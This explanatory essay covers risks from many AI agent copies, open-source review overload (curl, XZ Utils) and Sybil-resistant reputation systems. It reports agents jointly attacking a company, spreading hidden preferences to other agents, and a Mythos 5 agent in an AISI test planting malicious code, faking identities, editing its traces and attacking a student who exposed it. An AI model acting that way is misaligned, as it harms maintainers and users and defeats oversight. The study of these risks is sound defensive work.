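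The agents also influenced each other, so the 480 or more that joined aren't 480 separate pieces of evidence. Their joining doesn't show that each would have joined alone.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% were copies of Sol, so the incident isn't a clean test of how agents with identical weights behave. It is also some evidence that agents with different weights can fall into the same misconduct, at least if they come from the same developer and meet in one place.

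OpenAI never meant to release the internal model, and had switched off the filters that normally restrict Sol's use for hacking. The agents' assigned work was breaking into software, and many could continue for days. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. An agent that books flights for the public works under very different conditions.

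The record itself is also somewhat uncertain. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of Sol to read most of them, and they caught those copies making mistakes. These mistakes probably affect the basic counts less than the summaries of what agents were thinking.

Even with these caveats, the incident counts against the idea that misconduct by copies will average out. If the agents on the board had each decided separately with a one in eight chance of joining, about 67 of the 533 would have joined, and the chance of anything near 480 would have been practically zero. Their shared predicament, their contact with each other, or both raised the odds for nearly all of them together.

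### Spread from one agent to another

Anderson distinguishes two ways many agents might go wrong together. Misconduct may spread from one agent to the next, or a feature of their shared environment may affect them all directly. Two papers from 2026 report experiments on the first.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread openly, through ordinary messages. They gave six agents a coding project and secretly instructed one of them to win the others over to a cause. The causes ranged from whale welfare to AI supremacy over humans. To find persuasive instructions, they had a language model rewrite candidates over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if the notes it kept for itself clearly promoted the cause.

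Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones, but whether a cause spread depended heavily on the model. Support for AI supremacy spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one trial, Gemini agents dropped their coding work and wrote scripts to keep the new cause going. Few agents adopted the cause when the first agent could reach the group only through one intermediary.

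A second experiment measured whether an idea could travel further. Agents exchanged messages in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved of the conversation in files. An idea tends to keep spreading if each agent carrying it meets more than 1/p others, where p is the share of those it meets that it converts. When the messages told agents to do something, such as post an advertisement or delete files, agents that had saved the message among their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. At that rate, two meetings each would be enough for the idea to keep spreading (2 × 0.55 > 1). Agents that had saved the message elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of meetings and would have needed six each.

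This arithmetic helps explain why uniformity matters. Suppose half the agents in a network run a model that never accepts the message. An infected agent would then convert only about 27% of the agents it met at random, and two meetings would produce about 0.55 new cases instead of 1.1, so the idea would die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues also expected ideas to survive less well in a more varied population of agents.

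Ideas also changed as agents passed them on. After several retellings, a message about American dominance became a note about the type of computer the agents ran on. It was still spreading, but the agents that received it no longer shared the original aim.

This kind of spread was fairly easy to stop. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, and warned agents sometimes talked infected ones out of the idea. The messages mostly failed to catch on in a simulated social network, and the team found no very successful case on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. These results are consistent with a risk that is real but small at present. Copies can also share resistance as well as weakness, since every tested copy of Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the action messages.

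Hidden influence would be harder to stop with a warning. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested such influence on small open models, using odd associations the models had picked up in training. In one model, a preference for the number 613 went with a preference for lions. The researchers tried every number from 000 to 999 to find those with the strongest effect. They then instructed the first agent in a chain of six to favour one of these numbers and spread its preference, and gave the other five ordinary instructions. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal, excluding the few conversations that had mentioned lions.

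The preference for lions reached every agent in the chain but weakened at each step. With the most effective number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as the model normally would, and the sixth 9.4 times as often. The normal rate must have been below 0.08%, because no agent can name lions more than 100% of the time. The sixth agent therefore still named them in fewer than 1% of its answers. Random numbers had a smaller effect, which suggests that the chosen numbers carried the preference.

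Weckbecker and colleagues also found that influencing one agent in this way could make others answer factual questions less truthfully. That is closer to real misconduct than a preference for lions, but still far from hundreds of agents attacking a company. Their finding that the associations are specific to particular models matters more for the third premise. In a mixed group, several agents might repeat the number 613, but only those running the susceptible model would start to prefer lions. A checker running that model would be susceptible too, which is a problem for two-person rules.

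### A shared environment

The second route doesn't require agents to communicate. Many copies may use the same website or work on the same codebase, and something there may trigger the same disposition in each of them. The trigger could be an instruction hidden by an attacker or an accident, such as a form that requires information nobody has.

Anderson cites no experiment on this route, but the experiments on spread provide some indirect evidence. In the chain of six, the effect faded as the message passed from agent to agent. If a thousand copies read the same web page, each gets the message directly, as the first recipient in the chain did, so this fading would not protect any of them. This is an inference from small models, and a page would probably influence an agent less than a long conversation does.

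The Hugging Face attack began with an accident of this kind. Before they communicated, many agents were facing impossible tasks and had access to the same software store. They could also read the same paper, which led them to the same mistaken belief about the scorer. The board then let them encourage each other. Because their shared circumstances and their communication both contributed, we can't tell from the incident how many agents would have attacked the company without contact with the others.

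How well a defence based on rarity works depends on how many copies meet the same difficulty at once and how uniformly they respond. Suppose a fault on a travel site leaves 5% of a million agents stuck one morning. If 0.8% of these 50,000 misbehave, the site has 400 bad acts to deal with. If the 50,000 respond as uniformly as the agents on OpenAI's board, it has more than 45,000. The second figure is probably too high for agents that can't talk to each other, and the first may be too low for agents that are stuck. Rates of cheating vary widely between models, so the right number surely does too, and the site's owners would also need to know which model most of their visitors were running.

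## Open platforms and the limits of human review

Four hundred bad acts in one morning would overwhelm a site where three volunteers read every submission, but they may not be a problem for a travel site that screens its visitors automatically.

Open-source software projects are the best-documented example. Anyone may send them a bug report or a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide what to accept. Wiles (2026) writes in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* that people used to have to carve pull requests "out of granite with a chisel". That effort limited how many pull requests maintainers received. An agent can now write one in minutes, but a maintainer still has to check it.

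### When the backlog starts to grow

Software reviewers can fall behind just as the small wiki's volunteers did. If A submissions arrive each week and n reviewers can each check r of them, the backlog grows by A − n × r a week whenever A exceeds n × r.

A small project might have three maintainers who can each spare five hours a week for review. If each submission takes three hours to check, they can handle five a week. If seven arrive each week, the backlog after a year is 104, which would take about 21 weeks to clear even if nothing else came in.

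Delays grow even before submissions exceed the maintainers' capacity, because submissions don't arrive evenly. If arrivals and review times vary at random in the way queueing theory usually assumes, and we treat the three maintainers as one reviewer, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals). With a capacity of five submissions a week, that is one week at four submissions a week, two weeks at 4.5 and ten weeks at 4.9, so increasing submissions by less than a quarter can make the average wait ten times as long.

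Honest submissions use up capacity too. If honest people send four a week, this project can withstand at most one bad submission. If the same people start using agents and send five, it can't withstand any, even though nobody has become less honest.

Maintainers can avoid a backlog by reading faster, but they are then likely to miss more malicious changes. Suppose a three-hour review catches 95% of malicious changes and a one-hour skim catches 60%. Skimming lets maintainers review three times as many changes, but it also lets through 40% of the malicious ones instead of 5%. An attacker might therefore flood a project with submissions to get one particular change skimmed.

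### The flood at curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has published figures on its security reports throughout the flood.

In September 2025, seven curl maintainers were handling three or four vulnerability reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Assessing each report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people. curl had a bug bounty, which paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities, and people had begun submitting reports written by language models in the hope of being paid. Many of these were junk, including one in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that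 had never happened.

Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, according to LWN, a news site for open-source developers. That worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. ITPro reported in *A torrent of AI slop submissions* that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. Curl ended the bounty from February 1.

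The junk reports soon mostly stopped, but the total number of reports kept rising. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% of them identified confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as in 2024. By May, more than one was arriving each day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his working time on them. Over several days in late October, about ten arrived each day, according to his weekly email of October 24, 2026. That is about twenty times the September 2025 rate.

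Better models, rather than the end of the bounty, probably explain much of the improvement in quality. The models were improving over the same months, and in an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

Accurate reports also take longer to assess than obvious junk. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the cost of the scan. This may be an extreme case. But curl can't discard accurate reports because, as Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026), a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it.

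The curl project also tried to cope by accepting no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote afterwards that the maintainers had recovered their energy and that no emergency had come up, though he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had gained from the pause. Since October 26, curl has asked reporters to post less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions fell into that group. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Because of this, curl still handles serious flaws in private.

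In November, a scanning service that curl had chosen to join, run by Anthropic, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). At the September 2025 rate, that many reports would have taken about three months to arrive. Stenberg counts 36 of them as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and five as confirmed vulnerabilities. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. By December 5, the project had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication and had postponed another 25 findings from the scanner until after its next release, according to that day's weekly email.

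So far curl has kept going by sharing the work and postponing some of it, but it has a full-time lead developer and paying customers. Many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance, a concern that Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey described in Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

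### Careless, helpful and hostile senders

Few of the people behind these floods seem to mean harm. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many want to improve their profiles on GitHub, a code-hosting platform where recruiters look for talent. They can ask a model to pick projects, find problems in them and propose fixes, without using the software.

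A false report takes up the same amount of a maintainer's time whether its sender was lazy or malicious, but the motive affects which remedies work. Someone padding a CV will probably give up after enough rejections, while someone who wants to plant malicious code may need only one acceptance and will work harder to get it. Measures against the flood of submissions may therefore do little to stop sabotage, except by giving maintainers more time to review each one.

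GitHub now lets maintainers limit who may open pull requests. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that this addresses the problem of volume but not trust, because in two notable attacks, including the one on XZ Utils, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that were already trusted.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most Linux systems. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. In 2022 other accounts, which now look like part of a plot, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby and that his mental health had limited his work on it. He gave Jia Tan increasing responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

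A February 2024 release of the compression software XZ Utils contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it a month later because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. By then the backdoor had reached mainly the experimental and fast-updating editions of Linux.

Collin's limited capacity mattered here even though he didn't face thousands of submissions. He was overworked and on his own, so he welcomed help from the attacker, Jia Tan, who then became a reviewer and no longer had to get changes past Collin.

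The plot took more than two years and targeted one project. Few people would put in that much work, and those who did could keep up only a few false identities. Agents can't earn trust any faster, but their copies can build it in a thousand projects at once. If one identity needs three hours of skilled work a week at $50 an hour, two years of work costs about $15,600 per project. If an agent can do the same work for $2 of computing a week, it costs about $200. In the meantime the project receives good code, so its maintainers have little reason to be suspicious.

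### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the incident, which happened during the institute's own tests of seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

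Most of this came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It proposed a malicious change to a public project, then created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a university student had warned the maintainer, and that the agent tried to discredit the student from a second account.

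Coordination between copies played a smaller part. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, but the maintainer faced a single agent posing as several people.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. The nine runs aren't independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

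AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, which led the agent to believe it had to exceed its limits to solve the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI couldn't tell how far the agent believed it was still in a simulation. A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly. Confusion about what was real is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

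Human review worked in this case, but AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Here, the maintainer had only one suspicious change to consider, and a stranger had taken the time to examine it. Carefully reviewing fifty such changes would take the three maintainers in the earlier example ten weeks, with no time for anything else.

### Deposits

If submissions come in floods because they are cheap, a project can make them dearer. It could ask each sender for a deposit and return the money if it accepts the submission. A bad submission is then profitable on average only if:

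a·v > c + (1 − a)·d

Here a is the chance of acceptance, v is what acceptance is worth to the sender, c is the cost of submitting and d is the deposit. Suppose a junk report has a 1% chance of earning a $500 bounty and costs 10 cents to produce. With no deposit, it earns an average of $5, so a thousand of them make a profit of about $4,900. The profit disappears when d reaches (5 − 0.10)/0.99, or about $4.95.

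curl worked on the other side of the inequality. Ending the bounty took the money out of v, and the project didn't have to handle any payments. Credit for finding a flaw still has some value, which may be one reason why reports kept coming.

The right deposit depends heavily on the chance of acceptance (a) and the value of the prize (v). If better models raise the chance of acceptance to 10%, the deposit has to be about $55. If the prize is a backdoor worth $1 million to a criminal, even a 1% chance of success requires a deposit of about $10,100, which no volunteer project could ask of its contributors.

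Honest people also lose deposits. If curl had kept $5 for every report that wasn't a confirmed vulnerability, the average reporter this spring would have lost about $4.20. Refunding deposits for reports of ordinary bugs, which have made up about 43% of the total for much of this year, would cut the loss to about $2. Even a deposit this small shuts out people with no bank card, many teenagers, and anyone who won't risk money to help a stranger.

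A deposit works by making bad submissions unprofitable, so it doesn't deter an agent that isn't seeking profit. The Mythos 5 agent was trying to complete an exercise, and losing $5 would not have set it back, especially if the money was its principal's or stolen. The deposit does limit how often such an agent can try, since $1,000 covers only 200 rejections, but the agent may need to succeed only once.

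A required stake can stop an agent that has too little money. The security writer Bruce Schneier published emails from two agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). By its own account, one of them had a day to turn $4.75 into $10, and the only paid task it could have finished in time required a stake of $13.27. Any principal willing to add ten dollars could have removed that obstacle.

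### Vouching and staged rights

A project can also require newcomers to have a known contributor vouch for them. If the newcomer misbehaves, both lose their standing. This makes a good reputation harder for a stranger to earn without relying on money, so it can hinder an agent that losing a deposit wouldn't deter. But it also shuts out people who don't know anyone in the project, such as self-taught programmers and people far from the places where developers meet.

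However, one mistake can spread. If each member may vouch for three newcomers a year, and newcomers gain the same right after a year, one hostile member can become four after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. A project can slow this by making newcomers wait longer before they may vouch. When it catches a hostile member, it can also review everyone in the same chain of vouching.

With staged rights, a newcomer might at first only be allowed to comment, then to send one small change at a time, and much later to approve other people's work. Waiting is hard on honest newcomers with something urgent to fix. It can also stop agents in a hurry. Schneier's correspondent reported that one site deleted the correspondent's post because the account was less than seven days old, but an agent with no deadline can wait until its account is old enough.

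Maintainers may also start to judge the account instead of the code. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026) describes a study of 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. The maintainers closed about 98% without accepting them, most often without giving a reason. The article argues that maintainers now judge quality by account age and posting habits, which also counts against human beginners. It is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence, but the worry is plausible.

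The XZ Utils case shows the limits of both vouching and staged rights. Collin could have vouched for Jia Tan in good conscience, and Jia Tan's two years of useful work would have been enough to pass through almost any set of stages. Staged rights would have helped only if even the last stage had required a second person to approve each release.

### Automated first review

A program can check submissions before a person sees them. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in a pilot that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. At curl, AI tools help review code changes, but a person still approves each one.

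A filter raises the number of bad submissions a project can receive before its reviewers are overwhelmed, but there is still a limit. Suppose a filter stops 95% of bad submissions. If 100 arrive in a week, five get through, which is all the three maintainers can handle. If 200 arrive, the filter has to stop 97.5% to leave them with the same work. Each time the number of bad submissions doubles, the filter must halve the share it misses to keep the workload the same.

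Filters also turn away honest people whose work looks unusual, perhaps because they write in a second language or have found a kind of bug the program doesn't recognise. And an attacker can target the filter itself. The agents in AISI's tests tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them.

Schneier's other correspondent, itself an AI agent, looked at 257 communities on the social network Lemmy that ask new members to fill in an application. Eight used a very simple filter, a trap for language models hidden in the form, such as an instruction telling bots to answer a sum. This catches naive agents, which follow the instruction when a person would ignore it. A more careful agent would notice the trap, as the correspondent did.

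### Closing to strangers

The most drastic fix is to accept code only from existing project members, which GitHub now offers as a setting. This ends the flood of pull requests at once, and it may be a sensible choice for a tired maintainer whose product is finished.

Closing a growing project to newcomers can do it serious harm. By November 21, 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Only fourteen of them had contributed ten or more changes, and five of those fourteen were newcomers, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. If curl had been closed to newcomers, it would have lost more than a third of its most active contributors. Many newcomers were using AI, so the tools that add to the maintainers' work also bring them help.

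Refusing outside reports of vulnerabilities is riskier than refusing outside code, because the flaws remain in the software. In October curl fixed its first high-severity vulnerability in three years, which Anthropic had found and reported, according to Stenberg's weekly email of November 14, 2026. If curl had still been closed to reports, it might have learned of the flaw from an attack. Closing a project to outsiders also would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was already an xz maintainer.

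curl has chosen something milder for code. Each contributor may have only two pull requests open at a time, whether or not they use AI. Nobody is shut out completely, though the most productive helpers have to slow down. The limit assumes that each contributor has one account. Someone with fifty accounts could have a hundred pull requests open.

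## Reputation and voting when identities are cheap

Star ratings, online polls and petitions have the same weakness as curl's limit on pull requests, because they count accounts as a stand-in for people. This mostly works, since few people bother to open a second account.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had filed about 8.5 million comments for repeal, mostly in the names of real people who had never agreed to them. One 19-year-old college student had filed more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

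The FCC is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, so the fake ones may not have changed its decision. But they outnumbered the genuine comments by about four to one, which made the count worthless as a measure of public opinion.

The student did this with simple software, years before AI agents. But analysts could pick out most of the comments because they had nearly identical wording and used throwaway email addresses. Agents could word each comment differently. If the computing cost a tenth of a cent per comment, 7.7 million different comments would cost $7,700.

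### From past conduct to trust

A reputation system collects reports of how people behaved in past dealings and turns them into a score or record that strangers can consult. On the auction site eBay, for example, buyers and sellers comment on each other after a sale. These comments help buyers choose a seller and give sellers a reason to stay honest, because a bad comment may cost them money later. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite two studies in which negative comments lowered the prices sellers could get, at least for some products.

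Reputation systems only work if different names belong to different people and people can't easily drop a bad name. In a Sybil attack, one person opens many accounts that praise each other. In whitewashing, the other main attack, someone cheats under one name, drops it and returns under a new one. Friedman and Resnick retell a 1998 news report about a woman who joined an online support group with invented stories of an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, then to another, and was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS.

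Many reputation systems have no proven defence against either attack. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that they cope by keeping their formulas secret, avoiding high stakes, or using other information to spot cheats. Three theoretical results explain why doing better is hard.

### Why a network cannot count its members

Suppose a computer has to work out how many separate participants are behind a thousand names, and it has only their messages to go on. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that two participants can then prove they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one.

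But participants have unequal resources. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, perhaps someone with an old phone. An attacker whose server is a thousand times as fast can solve a thousand such puzzles in the same time, and so pose as a thousand participants.

The tests also have to happen simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to pass them one after another under any number of names.

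Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs ten accepted members to vouch for it, an attacker who has passed the test under ten names can use those ten to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can gain extra names if members test newcomers at different times. If there are 10,000 honest members and a newcomer needs 100 members to vouch for it, the attacker can present a different name to each group of 100 and get 100 names accepted.

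Douceur concludes that a network without a central authority can rule out Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every name at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for a name exceeds the number of hostile participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. The alternative is an authority that ties each name to a separate participant. Many websites rely on an outside authority for this. A site that allows one account per phone number, for instance, relies on phone companies not to hand out numbers too freely.

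Other sites have used CAPTCHAs, picture puzzles that test for human attention, which people have in roughly equal amounts. But people will sell their attention, and according to *Distributed Computing Column 43* (2011), 1,000 solutions already cost just a few dollars. Douceur's paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that, some claim, people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create", and agents now supply that time and energy.

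### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick studied whitewashing with a simple game. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history, but a player can take a new name at any time for free.

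If players treat newcomers well, a player who cheats in every round and changes names after each one gets 2 points a round, while an honest player gets 1.

The group can prevent this by letting established players sometimes cheat newcomers and requiring newcomers to put up with it. Suppose established players cheat them half the time. A newcomer then loses 1 point half the time and gains 1 point otherwise, for an average of 0. Someone who cheats and returns as a newcomer gets 2 + 0 = 2 points over two rounds, the same as an honest player. The group must therefore mistreat newcomers at least half the time, and slightly more often if many players leave each round, because some cheaters will leave before they can be mistreated as newcomers.

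Honest newcomers bear these dues too. A kinder rule, trusting newcomers at first and suspending all cooperation for a while whenever somebody cheats, would fail in a large group. Somebody would cheat or press the wrong key in almost every round, so the punishment would never end. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than requiring dues. If α is the share of players who leave and are replaced each round, the loss from dues is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring. With a tenth of players replaced each round, that is about 5%.

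### When cheating and starting again pays

On a real marketplace, the dues may be a fee, a period of probation, or a long run of small sales at low prices. Cheating and re-entering is profitable if:

g > f + w + d

Here g is the gain from cheating once, f is the fee for a new account, w is the cost of the work needed to rebuild a good reputation, and d is what the cheater loses by having to wait.

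Suppose a seller can gain $300 by taking payment for goods and never sending them. A new account costs $20, and buyers start to trust it after 60 days of small honest sales, which take 30 hours of work at $15 an hour. Building a new reputation therefore costs $470, so the seller would lose $170 by cheating, even without counting the wait. If an agent can do the same work for $6 of computing, a new reputation costs $26 and the seller makes $274 by cheating.

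The wait also matters much less when one person can run many agents. Someone with one account has to put up with 60 days of dull trading before each chance to cheat. Someone with sixty agents can start one account each day, so after the first 60 days an account comes off probation every day. If the probation period doubled, they could keep up the same rate by running twice as many accounts.

Copying therefore removes most of the labour and the need for patience. The seller must still pay the fee for every account, and each account must still spend time on probation, when the marketplace may notice that sixty of them behave suspiciously alike. To cheat a thousand times a day, the seller would need 60,000 accounts on probation and would pay $20,000 a day in fees. A fee of $294 per account would wipe out the profit.

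But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with players who stay for ten rounds on average and can expect to earn about 10 points. A unit of money is worth one point to poor players and a hundredth of a point to rich ones. The fee must be at least 100 units to cancel the one extra point a rich player gets by cheating, and no poor player would pay that to earn about 10 points.

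### Why no formula can spot the fakes

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of formulas, called symmetric reputation functions, can't recognise accounts that only praise each other. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if its scores stay the same when the accounts swap labels. Such a function uses information about who rated whom, but not about which accounts are real. An average of star ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

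The proof works by copying the whole network of ratings. Suppose 100 sellers rate each other, with Ann in first place and Bob in fiftieth. Bob creates 100 fake accounts and has them rate each other in the same pattern as the real ones. One of these accounts, a fake Ann, gets the same ratings from the fakes as Ann gets from the real sellers. Since the two halves are identical apart from their labels, a symmetric function has to give Ann and the fake Ann the same score, so Bob now controls an account that ties for first place.

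Bob may not need to copy the whole network. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version of the result, in which no symmetric ranking is safe even if each attacker can add only one extra account. Large copies used to be difficult in practice because somebody had to write all the reviews and keep the accounts looking active, but agents can do both.

The solution is to give up symmetry and measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the person asking. Dozens of accounts may vouch for the fake Ann, but the person asking has never dealt with any of them. Cheng and Friedman showed that some formulas of this kind resist Sybils. One ranks accounts by the length of the shortest chain of trust connecting them to the person asking, and Bob can't shorten his chain by adding fake accounts behind his own.

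With personal scores, however, there is no longer a single rating that everyone can look up, and a person who has never dealt with anyone has no starting point.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes combining several measures of reputation and letting the weakest one determine an account's score. Inflating one measure then doesn't help unless the attacker can inflate the others too. In the paper's simulations, networks of fake accounts and floods of machine-written papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. But the ranking also matched the quality of honest accounts less closely, and nobody has yet built the full system.

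### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without saying which one. It supplies the central authority that Douceur's argument calls for while letting people stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick described an early version, which they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, and explained it with an envelope and carbon paper:

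1. Alice writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The issuer checks that Alice has not had a credential before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet inside.
3. Alice takes out the sheet, which now bears the issuer's signature beside a pseudonym the issuer has never seen.
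4. She shows the sheet to a website, which checks the signature and lets her in.

Online, cryptography replaces the envelope. If Alice cheats, the site can ban her pseudonym and she can't get another, so the site doesn't need to impose dues on newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, each person gets one identifier for each social arena, such as a group of related forums. Newer designs let one credential produce a different pseudonym for every site, so that her pseudonyms on two sites can't be linked. Copying an agent a thousand times doesn't produce a thousand people to appear before the issuer, so copying alone doesn't get it more credentials.

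The check in the second step is the difficult part. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person to collect one pseudonym each. Because everyone has only one body, nobody can attend two parties held at the same time, so this comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises instead and has issued credentials to more than ten million people.

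Such checks also raise privacy problems. Kenya suspended Worldcoin's scanning in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in 2024. Even the envelope scheme can leak information. If Alice collects a credential at noon and a new pseudonym appears on an AIDS forum at 12:05, the issuer can guess that it is hers. Friedman and Resnick therefore advise waiting a random length of time before using a new pseudonym.

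Credentials also shut some people out. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others can't travel to a scanner or don't want to use one. Someone whose credential is stolen can be locked out for life if the issuer refuses to replace it. If the issuer does replace it, the thief and the owner may both have a working pseudonym, because in the envelope scheme the issuer doesn't know which one to cancel. Credentials that expire every year would limit the damage, but the issuer would have to check everyone again each year.

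Finally, people can rent out their credentials. Suppose one in a hundred people in a city of a million would do so for $5 a month. An attacker could rent 10,000 identities for $50,000 a month. The restaurant owner who wants two hundred fake diners would pay $1,000, which may be more than a bad review is worth to him. For a company with billions of dollars at stake in a public consultation, even $50,000 would be negligible.

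An issuer could make renting harder by asking for a fresh face scan each time someone uses a credential. But the scans would intrude further on privacy and prevent people from letting their own agents use the credential. A site that does allow agents can't easily tell whether one is working for the credential's holder or for a renter.

### Tying agents to principals

When a site counts agents without regard to who runs them, a small number of people can control a large number of accounts. This happened on Moltbook, a social network where agents write posts and vote on them. Soon after the site opened in January 2026, the security firm Wiz got into its database and found that more than 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how many agents an owner could register, and one Wiz researcher said his agent had registered 500,000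 accounts by itself.

An agent identifier addresses this by linking each agent to its principal. The principal proves who they are to a registrar. The registrar gives each of the principal's agents a digital certificate, which the agent uses to sign its actions. The certificate doesn't have to reveal the principal's name to every website, as long as it shows which agents share a principal and a court can find out who that is.

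A website can then impose a group limit, a cap on what all of one principal's agents may do in total. With one vote per principal, Moltbook would have had at most 17,000 votes on any question instead of 1.5 million. If one principal's fifty agents sent code to curl, they could have only two pull requests open among them.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that links the responsible user, the agent's code and a public record for holding the user accountable. Without the link to the code, a user could build a good reputation with one program and then swap in another. The evidence so far consists of simulations and a prototype used to measure the overhead of checking these links.

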